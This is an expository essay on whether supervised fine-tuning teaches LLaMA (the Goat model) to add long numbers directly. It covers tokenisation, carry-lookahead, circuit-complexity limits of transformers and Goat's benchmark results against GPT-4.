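# Can supervised fine-tuning alone teach a language model to add large numbers directly, and does it learn a procedure or memorise?

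## The task, the training method and the rival explanations

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. After training on an enormous amount of writing, it can answer questions, translate and write computer code, but such models have had trouble adding two long numbers for years. Researchers like addition as a test case because the method taught in school works for numbers of any length, and a short program can generate and check as many sums as they want. A model that gets these sums right may have learned a method, or it may only have memorised many examples.

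In *Goat*, Liu and Low (2023) further trained LLaMA, an open model from Meta, on sums generated by a program. The model then added two 16-digit numbers directly, without written working, and was right about 97% of the time on sums outside its training data. Liu and Low concluded that it had learned the pattern of addition and was not just memorising. The wider literature has not settled on that reading. De Leeuw et al. (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, note that published results support both generalisation and something like a lookup table. Part of the difficulty is that "memorising" and "learning a procedure" can each mean several things, and distinguishing those meanings requires knowing how a model produces a number.

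### How a model writes a number

A language model produces text in units called tokens, one at a time, from left to right. At each step the network takes in the question and whatever part of the answer already exists, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one (for arithmetic, usually the likeliest), appends it and runs the network again. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, express this as a product. For a question Q and an answer A made of the tokens T₁ to Tₙ:

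P(A | Q) = P(T₁ | Q) × P(T₂ | Q, T₁) × … × P(Tₙ | Q, T₁, …, Tₙ₋₁)

The model cannot go back and change an earlier token. It can work around this by writing intermediate steps before its answer, which researchers call a scratchpad or chain of thought. A direct answer has no such steps, so its first token already contains the leading digit of the sum. The usual score is exact match, the share of answers in which every digit is right, so a 17-digit answer with one wrong digit counts as a failure.

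A token can contain several digits, depending on the model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. LLaMA's tokeniser splits 74815 into five tokens, one per digit, while GPT-4's splits it into two, 748 and 15. Some older tokenisers were less regular. In GPT-3's, for example, 710 may have its own token while 711 does not, so two numbers of the same length can be split differently (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*).

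Regular groups of three also cause a difficulty, because the tokeniser counts them from the left, while place value runs from the right. Singh and Strouse use the example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The tokens are 830, 208 and 0 for the first operand (one of the two numbers being added), 352, 945 and 6 for the second, and 118, 315 and 36 for the answer. The first token of each operand covers the millions down to the ten-thousands, while the first token of the answer covers the ten-millions down to the hundred-thousands, so the model cannot simply add the tokens in matching positions. Writing the numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080, lines up the groups of the operands and the answer again.

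Both kinds of tokeniser remain in use. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 group digits in threes from the left, and that Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 take them singly. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists early Llama versions among the single-digit models and newer ones among those with tokens for every number of up to three digits. A finding about one Llama model may therefore not carry over to the next. Models that take digits singly still have to align the two numbers. To add a 16-digit number and an 8-digit one, the model has to pair the first digit of the short number with the ninth digit of the long one.

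### Supervised fine-tuning, LoRA and "zero-shot"

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of an already trained model on pairs of question and correct answer. In one of Liu and Low's examples the prompt is "1463456 + 2107" and the target is the same sum followed by "= 1465563". For each token of the target, the training algorithm feeds the network the question and the correct tokens so far, and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the correct next token more probable. Over a dataset of pairs (x, y), it looks for the weights that maximise

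Σ over pairs, Σ over positions t, of log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Neither this formula nor the data contains a rule of addition, and the score does not depend on how the network arrives at the digits. The network can raise its score either by storing the answer to a training sum or by computing it, so a low training error does not show which it has done.

The 2023 experiment used SFT alone, but in current models SFT is often only the first of several stages. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studies addition in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers followed SFT with training on preferred answers and then with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

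Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), takes less. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so an input x gives W₀x + BAx. Training changes only B and A. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. After training, adding BA into W₀ gives a model that is no larger or slower than the original. *BaLoRA* (2026) still builds on this scheme.

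Each 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, which Liu and Low chose, B and A together hold about 524,000, or 3% as many. These additions could still have room for memorised answers, because Liu and Low adapted four matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. That gives about 67 million trainable numbers for about a million training examples.

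In this literature, "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) uses "147 + 255 = " as its zero-shot prompt and puts a solved sum, 359 + 276 = 635, in front of it for the one-shot prompt. A zero-shot score doesn't imply that the model is new to the task. Liu and Low's model, for example, answers zero-shot after extensive fine-tuning on arithmetic.

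### Why the leftmost digit is hard

The school method aligns the two numbers and works from the right. Count the columns from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits in column i aᵢ and bᵢ. With cᵢ for the carry that enters the column, and c₀ = 0, the method is:

- answer digit: sᵢ = the last digit of aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ
- carry to the next column: cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise

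A model that answers directly has to write the leftmost digit first, even when that digit depends on the units column. In 4482 + 5517, every column adds up to 9, so the answer is 9999. If the last digit of the second number changes from 7 to 8, the units column adds up to 10 and carries 1 to the tens. The tens column then also reaches 10, and the carry continues through the hundreds and thousands, giving 10000. The correct first digit changes from 9 to 1 because of a difference in the units column alone.

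How a column treats an incoming carry depends on the sum of its two digits. If the sum is 8 or less, no carry leaves the column, whether or not one comes in. If it is 10 or more, a carry always leaves. If it is exactly 9, a carry leaves only if one comes in. A carry chain is a run of columns that each sum to 9 and pass a carry from right to left. In 4482 + 5518, the units column starts the carry and the chain is three columns long. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, also count the starting column, so they would give the length as four. A run of columns that sum to 9 with no carry coming in, as in 4482 + 5517, is just as demanding, since the model has to establish that no carry is coming.

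Writing the answer backwards would make addition much easier. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that the model could then work out each carry from the answer digit it had just written. If two operand digits sum to 9 and the answer digit in their column is 0, a carry has passed through, and if it is 9, none has. In the normal order, this help comes only after the first digit of a chain, so that digit is the hardest to get right. Once the model has written the 1 of 10000, the first 0 follows from the 1 and the column 4 + 5, and the later 0s follow in the same way.

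People can also add from left to right. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, GASING, which corrects digits on the left when a carry turns up later. A model that answers directly can't go back and correct digits. It has the information it needs, because it receives both operands in full before it writes anything, but it must work out the carry internally before writing the first digit.

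### Four explanations of a right answer

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 4482 + 5518 correctly. There are at least four ways in which this could come about.

**Lookup** means recalling the answer to a sum that was in the training data. Under this explanation, the model gives 10000 because the training data contained that exact question and answer. Lookup could not produce the answer to 4482 + 5519 if that sum was missing from the data.

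**Case-based answering** means answering from similar training sums. A model might get 42 + 57 right because its training data contain close neighbours such as 41 + 57 and 42 + 56. The term comes from *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which defines it by the model's behaviour, without assuming that the network searches a store of examples. Answers are case-based if removing similar sums from training greatly reduces accuracy, whereas removing them should make little difference to a model that has learned the rule. Hu and colleagues also count plain repetition of training examples as case-based, but this kind of lookup is worth treating separately because, unlike interpolation between neighbours, it can't answer new sums.

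**A partial procedure** is a computation that works on unseen sums, but only within limits. Baeumel and colleagues describe a simple one, which predicts the carry into a column using only the digits in the next column to the right. This is enough to find the first digit of 147 + 293, because the tens make 13 and a carry is certain. In 147 + 255 the tens make 9, so the carry depends on the units, which the rule ignores, and choosing between 3 and 4 as the first digit is a guess. Other partial procedures might handle any carry chain, but only in numbers no longer than those in the training data. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue for a related view in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, that models learn shortcuts from a few input digits to one output digit, starting with the simplest.

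**A full procedure** gives the right sum for all operands the model can read. The school method is one example, but a different algorithm would also qualify. Yan and colleagues similarly define rules as algorithms that hold for all valid inputs.

These explanations can be true of the same model at once. A dataset of a million sums may well include most pairs of very small numbers, and the model could recall the answers to those and compute the rest.

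Following a procedure also requires memory, so the useful question is what the model has memorised and which sums that lets it solve. Hu and colleagues point out that someone who adds 42 and 57 by columns still relies on remembering that 2 + 7 and 4 + 5 are both 9, facts they call unit rules. Column addition needs 100 unit rules, one for each pair of digits, or 200 if one lists the cases with and without a carry separately, and these are enough for numbers of any length. In a pure lookup, the unit rules are the sums themselves, so a table for two three-digit groups needs a million entries, and one for two 16-digit numbers needs around 10³². Hu and colleagues call reasoning rule-based when the set of unit rules is finite and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover it. The second condition matters more here, because any table for numbers of limited length is finite.

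### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the results we should expect if only one of the explanations applied to a model. In the "withheld region" test, the experimenter removes a whole block of neighbouring sums from training and tests the model on them. In the "changed symbols" test, the experimenter replaces the digits with other symbols, such as letters.

| Test | Lookup | Case-based answering | Partial procedure | Full procedure |
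|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random unseen sums | Fails | Good where training sums lie close together, poor where they are sparse | Good, if few sums exceed the limits | Good |
| Withheld region | Fails | Clear fall, worst far from the edge of the region | Little change, if training still covers the necessary digit combinations | Little change, on the same condition |
| Numbers longer than in training | Fails | Poor | Abrupt fall if the limit is one of length, otherwise a gradual one | Good, with at most a slow decline |
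| Changed symbols | Fails | Poor | Poor, unless the model can translate the symbols | Good, if the procedure does not depend on the familiar digits |
| Long carry chains | No special effect | Errors where neighbouring sums have a different carry | Fall once the chain exceeds the reach of the procedure | No special fall |

The easiest test is to give the model random sums it hasn't seen. For long numbers, success on this test almost immediately rules out lookup. It also counts against the simplest form of case-based answering, in which the model copies from whole training sums that resemble the new one. If a million training sums were spread evenly over all pairs of 16-digit numbers, the nearest one to a new sum would typically match it in only about the first three digits of each operand, so a model that copied from it could not get the remaining digits. The model could still draw on similar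 fragments of sums, a few columns wide, but this is hard to distinguish from following a partial procedure.

It is much harder to tell a partial procedure from a full one. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits sum to 9, so Baeumel and colleagues' one-column rule has to guess about one digit in ten. Half of those guesses are right, which makes the rule correct on about 95% of digits. (They put the figure at 97.4% for the leading digit, because they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely.) On random 16-digit operands, the rule gets about 46% of complete answers right. A two-column rule gets about 93% right, and a three-column rule gets more than 99%. A procedure can therefore have an exact-match score in the high nineties and still fail half the time on long chains. Long chains are so rare among random sums that an experimenter has to construct them.

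A network that has learned the full procedure may also score below 100%. If it makes a random error in one column out of a thousand, it will get about 98% of 16-column sums right and about 90% of 100-column sums. Bie and colleagues model carry errors this way, with success probability (1 − p)ⁿ for n risky columns, where p is the chance of an error in each. Accuracy should then decline smoothly with the number of columns, with no sudden drop at the longest trained length. Yan and colleagues add that accuracy should never rise as numbers get longer.

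The test with changed symbols is harder to interpret than the others. Yan and colleagues require a model that has grasped addition to perform equally well when arbitrary symbols replace the digits one for one. That seems too strict for judging whether a model has learned a procedure or memorised, since a pocket calculator carries out a full procedure but cannot add letters. A model could fail because it has no general method or because it cannot translate the symbols back into digits, and distinguishing the two would require a separate test of the translation.

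## What theory says about adding without written steps

The school method takes one step per column, because each carry depends on the one before it. Today's language models are transformers, which are networks built as a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens to each position, and a small feed-forward network then processes it there. LLaMA uses the same 32 layers whether it adds two-digit or 16-digit numbers, so it can't add a layer for each extra column. Addition doesn't have to go column by column, though. If it did, a model without a scratchpad would run out of layers on a long enough sum, and its right answers could only come from memory or a shortcut.

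### Finding all the carries at once

Write gⱼ = 1 if the digits of column j sum to 10 or more, so that it generates a carry, and pⱼ = 1 if they sum to exactly 9, so that it passes one on, with 0 otherwise. The school rule for carries then becomes

cᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ or (pᵢ and cᵢ)

This still defines each carry by the previous one. Substituting the earlier carries one after another removes them:

- c₁ = g₀
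- c₂ = g₁ or (p₁ and g₀)
- c₃ = g₂ or (p₂ and g₁) or (p₂ and p₁ and g₀)

In general, the carry into column i is 1 if some column to its right generates a carry and all the columns between them pass it on. This is the carry-lookahead formula, which designers of computer chips also use. Its right-hand side contains only g's and p's, and each of those depends on a single column. Here it is for 2647 + 3358:

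| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the digits | 5 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Generates a carry (g) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Passes a carry on (p) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carry coming in (c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer digit | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The carry into the thousands is c₃ = 0 or (1 and 0) or (1 and 1 and 1) = 1, so the first digit of the answer is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. This calculation doesn't use c₁ or c₂. Four people could each work out one digit of the answer from its column and the digits to the right, without waiting for the others.

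Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, state the same rule as a search. Going right from the column in question, find the first column that does not sum to 9. If it sums to 10 or more, a carry arrives, and if it sums to 8 or less, none does. (One later formula in their proof has columns passing a carry on from a sum of 8, which is a slip, since their own recursion has the correct 9.)

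With this shortcut, the formula for the carry into column i has i terms, so adding two 16-digit numbers takes only 136 terms in all. A complete table of sums would be just as fast, because a machine could compare the question with every entry at once. Speed alone therefore doesn't distinguish a procedure from a lookup, but the table would be far larger, with 10³² entries.

### Shallow circuits and transformers

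Circuit theory gives an exact meaning to "a fixed number of stages". A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates that turns input bits into output bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. A problem belongs to the class AC⁰ if circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve it with a depth that stays the same for every input length n and a size that grows no faster than some power of n. The gates may have any number of inputs. Addition is in AC⁰ because a few gates per column find the g's and p's, one layer of ANDs forms the terms, one layer of ORs gives the carries, and a few more gates produce the digits.

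The class TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that AC⁰ circuits provably cannot compute majority, so TC⁰ is strictly larger than AC⁰.

Transformers resemble such circuits because each layer handles all positions in parallel and the number of layers is fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that TC⁰ circuits can reproduce everything a transformer computes if the number of bits in its internal values is proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends this limit to precision far higher than is used in practice. If certain complexity classes differ, as most specialists believe, a transformer of this kind cannot solve systems of linear equations in general,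 however large it is, but addition is well within the limit.

The theorem concerns inputs that grow without bound, so it rules out very little for 16-digit sums. It also doesn't cover models that use their own earlier output as input. It therefore applies exactly to the first digit of a direct answer, when the model has written nothing yet, but later digits can draw on earlier ones.

An upper limit on what transformers can do doesn't prove that they can do everything below it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that slightly idealised transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰, matching the upper limit, if they receive enough blank tokens after the input as working space. A plain request for a sum has no such blanks, so the stronger evidence for direct answers comes from Feng and colleagues, who constructed transformers that add.

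### How precision changes the picture

A computer stores each number in a network with a limited number of bits. Feng and colleagues compared low precision, where that number stays constant however long the input is, with standard precision, where it grows with log n. They regard 32-bit numbers as a realistic example of the latter. For a fixed number of layers, they proved the following about how wide the network has to be:

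| Task | Low precision | Standard precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two n-digit numbers | Width proportional to n² is enough | Constant width is enough |
| Adding many numbers | No power of the input size is enough | Constant width is enough |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | No power of the input size is enough | Width proportional to n² is enough |

Their low-precision adder performs carry-lookahead addition in three blocks. The first uses attention to copy all the digits of both operands to the position of the next answer digit. The second computes the column sums, the g's and p's, the carries and the answer digits, and the third selects the digit to write next. The adder writes from left to right, as a direct answer must. Its width depends on n, so each maximum length needs its own network. The standard-precision adder's width stays fixed as the operands grow, but its numbers need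 more bits.

The theorems also cover tokens of several digits, but only if the digits are grouped from the right, so that 13215 becomes 13 and 215. Addition then works as before, in base 1000. The argument also applies to LLaMA's tokeniser, which makes each digit a separate token, but not to tokenisers that group digits from the left.

Feng and colleagues trained small transformers of three and five layers from scratch. Accuracy on addition stayed above 94% up to 32 digits at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision, but adding three numbers and multiplying went much worse at 16 bits. This is roughly what the theory predicts. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, a later and larger model, fit the theory less well, because compressing the model to 4 bits made it clearly less accurate on all three tasks, including plain addition. The theorem doesn't cover that case. For decimal digits, its low-precision adder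 has to store values up to at least 40, which takes more than 4 bits. The adder's weights are also chosen for the purpose, whereas compression rounds the weights that training produced.

### Why multiplication is harder

When two numbers are added, the carry is never more than 1, but a single column in a long multiplication may have to add up many products. Multiplying 10001 by 10101 gives 101020101, whose middle digit, 2, is the number of nonzero digits in 10001. Replacing 10001 with 10101 gives 102030201, whose middle digit is 3. A circuit that multiplies long numbers can therefore be used to count ones, and so to compute whether they are in the majority. AC⁰ circuits can't compute majority, so they can't multiply long numbers either. Feng and colleagues use a general version of this argument in their proof.

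With standard precision the obstacle disappears, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers can multiply. In practice, though, Liu and Low could not train their model to reliably answer multi-digit multiplications directly, even though the same kind of fine-tuning worked for addition. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) attributes such failures to training. It analyses a model that learned to multiply through implicit chain of thought, which starts with written steps and gradually removes them. This model had learned to combine the right distant digits, which ordinary training does not encourage.

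*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that diagnosis, arguing that the digits are far apart only because we write numbers in a line. A network of 321 parameters can multiply by repeating local steps if the products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid. This is a good argument about multiplication itself, but it doesn't help a model that has to read a line of text and answer at once.

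### Learning with intermediate steps

Liu and Low explained the difference between addition and multiplication with the help of a theorem by Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. It shows that there are tasks with both of these properties:

- If the training data include the intermediate steps, a simple network learns the task to any desired accuracy, and the number of training updates it needs grows only as a power of the input size.
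- If the data contain only questions and answers, no learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time does noticeably better than guessing.

Written steps help because each one is easy. In written addition, for example, each step depends on only two digits and a carry, however long the numbers are. During training the network sees the correct earlier steps, so it can learn each step separately. When it later relies on its own steps, errors can accumulate, but the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of an error at each step.

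Wies and colleagues illustrate this with parity, the question of whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. In their version, the network must also discover which half of the input bits matter. The intermediate steps give the parity of pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on. A transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018, easily learned the 32-bit version with these steps. Without them, it had learned nothing after more than two million training updates.

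The positive half of the theorem covers every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, including addition with written steps. The proof is for recurrent networks, an older type that reads its input one symbol at a time. The negative half depends on unproven but widely held assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory. It shows only that some unlearnable tasks exist, not that direct multiplication is one of them or that direct addition isn't. Wies and colleagues write that it is still unclear which tasks need decomposition. Liu and Low use "learnable" differently, to mean that their own model reached high accuracy on a task within a set amount of training.

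Wies and colleagues cite, among other evidence for intermediate steps, an experiment by Nye and colleagues in which a model got more than 99% of 8-digit additions right with written steps and about 35% without. A year later, LLaMA was adding 16-digit numbers directly, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding from such results that addition needs written steps.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

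Three claims about transformers and addition are easy to confuse: that some choice of weights makes a transformer add correctly, that training finds such weights, and that a particular trained model has them. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) similarly distinguishes between models that fail because no suitable weights exist and those that fail because the training algorithm can't find them. Feng and colleagues' constructions show that suitable weights exist for addition, but they involve no training.

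Transformers can represent parity but have great trouble learning it. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), this is because changing any one bit changes the answer, which makes the loss landscape steeper as inputs grow. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weight settings that compute functions this sensitive make up a vanishingly small region of all possible settings, which a random starting point almost certainly misses.

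Addition is much less sensitive than parity. A digit seven columns to the right of the one being written affects it only if all six columns between them sum to 9, which happens in one random sum in a million. This probably makes direct addition easier to learn than parity. If anything, it also favours a partial procedure that ignores distant columns, because random training sums contain plenty of evidence about nearby columns and almost none about distant ones, and ignoring the distant ones causes few extra errors.

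There is no general guarantee that training on question-and-answer pairs will teach a model the full addition procedure. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) cite Gold's 1967 theorem that no learner can identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs. Any finite list of sums fits addition, but it also fits infinitely many other functions that give the same answers on the list and different answers elsewhere. Addition itself may still be learnable if the network and its training favour it over those other functions.

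The strongest positive results come from training on the individual steps of addition. Papazov and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on symbol-by-symbol records of the school method, using numbers of at most three digits. The networks then added 5,000-digit numbers. In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, can learn binary addition exactly, and that 40 examples are enough for two 10-bit numbers. Each example is a single step of the algorithm, the proof requires infinitely wide networks, and the trained system has to run repeatedly to finish a sum. Neither result applies to a transformer fine-tuned on sums and their answers, without the steps.

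Correct answers alone may not show that a particular model has learned addition. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, proved that certifying a model from its answers can take exponentially many examples. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), by contrast, proves that one very small network adds every pair of whole numbers correctly. The network learned binary addition from all 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, under a training method that rewards simplicity. The best conventionally trained recurrent networks in the comparison never exceeded 79.4% on the test sums. The proof was possible because the network has only a handful of units, one of which holds the carry. LLaMA's 7 billion weights are too many to read this way, so whether it has learned addition has to be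 judged from experiments.

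## The 2023 experiment: LLaMA fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic

### Direct addition before 2023

Before Liu and Low's experiment, language models that answered addition questions directly had mostly done badly, and researchers tended to blame the tokenisers. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023), a blog post about GPT-2, reports that 916 of the first 10,000 numbers have their own token, including 54, 72 and 126. It argues that a model therefore can't use the normal method to add 54 and 72, and has to memorise the answer, as it does for nearly all other two-digit sums and most three-digit ones.

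Liu and Low drew on an experiment in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021). Nogueira and his co-authors fine-tuned a 220-million-parameter version of T5, a pretrained model from Google, on 1,000 questions such as "What is 52 plus 148?" and had it write the answer directly, leftmost digit first. With numbers written in their usual form, the model barely learned to add two-digit numbers and got no answers right for numbers of five or more digits. One explanation they offer is that T5's tokeniser splits numbers irregularly. For example, 132 might become 1 and 32, while 232 becomes 23 and 2.

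Accuracy was much higher when the digits were separated by spaces, which force the tokeniser to treat each digit separately, but it still fell to zero at 15 digits. Writing the place value after each digit, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", kept accuracy close to 100% up to 15 digits.

Liu and Low cite the failure at five digits without mentioning that the model had only 1,000 training examples. In an appendix, Nogueira and colleagues report that after ten million examples, the same model got 97.9% of sums of up to 30 digits right in the usual notation, and almost all the other notations passed 99.9%. Irregular tokens made addition much slower to learn, but not impossible. They also didn't force the model to memorise whole sums, since ten million examples cover almost none of the possible 30-digit ones. The model could have memorised how pairs of tokens add up, which is closer to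 what a person does with single digits.

Other researchers had used scratchpads, as Nye and colleagues did for 8-digit addition. Liu and Low wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to show that supervised fine-tuning alone could teach a large language model to add large numbers directly, with no special techniques. The T5 result makes that claim less striking. The 2023 experiment was new in achieving this with a general-purpose model, ordinary notation and about a million examples spread over four operations.

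### The data and the training

Liu and Low generated their million or so questions and answers with a Python script. The questions cover addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the operands in additions and subtractions have up to 16 digits. The script drew these operands evenly on a logarithmic scale, which makes every length about equally likely. Drawing them evenly from the whole range would have produced mostly 16-digit numbers, because 90% of the whole numbers below 10¹⁶ have 16 digits.

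This choice affects how much practice the model got with each kind of sum. If a quarter of the questions were additions and the script chose the two operands independently, the model would have seen only about 1,000 sums of two 16-digit numbers. It would also have seen about 1,000 sums of two one-digit numbers, and because there are fewer than 100 of these, each would have come up ten times or more. Liu and Low acknowledge that small numbers may repeat.

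To make the model respond to ordinary requests, the researchers had ChatGPT write hundreds of templates, such as "Compute {arithmetic}" and "I am looking for the value of {arithmetic}. Can you help?" The script put each problem into a randomly chosen template and varied the format, for example by removing spaces or replacing a multiplication sign with "times".

The target answer for an addition repeats the problem before giving the sum. The repetition contains no carries or partial sums, so the answer still counts as direct. But it gives the network a few dozen extra tokens before the first digit of the sum, which a transformer can in principle use as working space. These tokens probably don't explain the result, because Liu and Low also trained the model in a simplified setting where the target was only the sum, and it could still learn addition.

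The fine-tuned model is called Goat, for "good at arithmetic tasks". It is the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, fine-tuned with LoRA for one pass through the data, or roughly 8,000 updates on batches of 128 examples. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory is enough for the training. Training on 100,000 examples of 8-digit addition alone took about an hour and a half and gave near-perfect accuracy.

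### The scores

Liu and Low report exact match and a more lenient measure, digit match, which is 1 minus the share of wrong characters. They added digit match because GPT-4 scored almost zero by exact match on many tasks with large numbers, although most of its digits were correct.

Liu and Low gave Goat and GPT-4 the same questions with the same prompts, using the version of GPT-4 available on 10 May 2023. In the table, 16D+8D means a 16-digit number plus an 8-digit one. The first three rows come from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, and Liu and Low added the other three.

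| Addition task | GPT-4, exact match | Goat, exact match | GPT-4, digit match | Goat, digit match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D+3D | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 4D+4D | 98.8% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 5D+5D | 94.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| 8D+8D | 92.1% | 97.8% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| 16D+8D | 9.4% | 97.1% | 70.4% | 99.6% |
| 16D+16D | 94.1% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Both models also got every one-digit and two-digit sum right. Goat did almost as well on subtraction, scoring 96.3% on pairs of 16-digit numbers, compared with 59.6% for GPT-4.

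At 16D+16D, about 0.3% of the digits in Goat's answers are wrong, or roughly one digit in every 20 answers. Only one answer in 42 is wrong, so a wrong answer must contain about two wrong digits on average. This fits Liu and Low's description of answers that generally have the right length and very few incorrect digits, which fall somewhere in the middle of the number.

Goat's accuracy hardly depends on length. If each column carried the same risk of error, accuracy would fall from 98.3% at four digits to about 93% at 16, but it was 97.6%. Some of the errors must therefore have a cause other than the number of columns, although the four-digit and 16-digit questions come from different test sets and may not be strictly comparable.

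#### Comparing a specialist with a generalist

Goat had just been fine-tuned on a very large number of arithmetic problems, with numbers of the same lengths as in the test, while GPT-4 is a general model that answered without this preparation. GPT-4's lower score could therefore reflect the lack of fine-tuning, and a fair comparison would have given both models the same training. Format can also matter. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, point out that the same model's score on BIG-bench arithmetic varies a lot with the number of worked examples in the prompt. They attribute the lost accuracy to misunderstanding the required format and argue that fine-tuning measures arithmetic ability more accurately.

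The comparison is even more lopsided for multiplication and division, because Goat wrote out steps while GPT-4 answered directly. Liu and Low noticed this and also asked GPT-4 to "solve it step by step", which improved its accuracy only slightly. This objection doesn't apply to addition, where both models answered directly.

On pairs of 16-digit numbers, GPT-4 scored 94.1% and Goat scored 97.6%. GPT-4's result is as important as Goat's because it shows that a general model could already add very long numbers directly in May 2023, without any fine-tuning by the people who tested it. Goat's clearest advantage is in adding a 16-digit number to an 8-digit number, where GPT-4 nearly always failed.

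That failure is odd, since adding an 8-digit number to a 16-digit one ought to be easier than adding two 16-digit numbers. Liu and Low tentatively suggest that GPT-4's tokeniser made the operands hard to align. It groups digits in threes from the left, so a 16-digit number ends in a one-digit token and an 8-digit number in a two-digit token. As a result, no token in the shorter number covers the same place values as a token in the longer one, whereas the tokens of two equally long numbers always line up.

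Misalignment between the two operands looks like a more serious problem than misalignment between the operands and the answer. GPT-4 got only 5.9% of the 16D+16D sums wrong. If Liu and Low drew the operands evenly, about 60% of those sums have 17-digit answers, whose tokens don't line up with those of the operands. GPT-4 must then have got at least nine in ten of these right.

### What the model could and could not learn

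The model learned to answer some tasks directly but not others. Liu and Low classified each task as learnable or unlearnable by training the model on it separately, in the simplified setting.

| Task | Example | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 59265395 → 59265395 | Yes |
| Splitting by place value | 4536 → 4000 + 500 + 30 + 6 | Yes |
| Comparing | 8116449, 97863 → 8116449 > 97863 | Yes |
| Ordering | 3568, 9591, 8061 → 3568, 8061, 9591 | Yes |
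| Addition | 1270769 + 264985867430 = 264987138199 | Yes |
| Subtraction | 40920 − 6173772696 = −6173731776 | Yes |
| Multiplying by one digit | 591714761929184 × 4 = 2366859047716736 | Yes |
| Dividing by one digit | 339229815457 ÷ 4 = 84807453864, remainder 1 | Yes |
| Multiplying by several digits | 6983387 × 16919 = 118151924653 | No |
| Dividing by several digits | 64729486 ÷ 472 = 137138, remainder 350 | No |

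There are a few exceptions. Multiplying by 400, for example, is learnable because it amounts to multiplying by 4 and copying two zeros.

For the unlearnable tasks, Liu and Low trained Goat to write out steps that are each learnable. To multiply 397 by 4429, it splits 397 into 300 + 90 + 7, multiplies 4429 by each part and adds the products one at a time, so its multiplication relies partly on direct addition. With these steps it got 96.8% of 6-digit by 6-digit products right. In a separate test with 4-digit numbers, exact match stayed at zero without any steps. The gradual adding was crucial, while the splitting made little difference.

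#### Two-digit multiplication as a case of memorising

Liu and Low class even two-digit by two-digit multiplication as unlearnable, although the model could eventually answer such questions directly. It did this by overfitting (fitting the particular training examples instead of a general pattern) to a list of all the possible problems, and needed nearly ten passes through the list to reach about 90% accuracy. With written steps, it reached comparable accuracy in a single pass.

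This shows roughly what memorising looks like in this model. Storing the 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers took many repetitions and still left about one in ten wrong. By comparison, Goat learned to add 16-digit numbers with 97.6% accuracy in one pass, in which it would hardly ever have seen the same long sum twice, so recall of stored answers can't explain both results.

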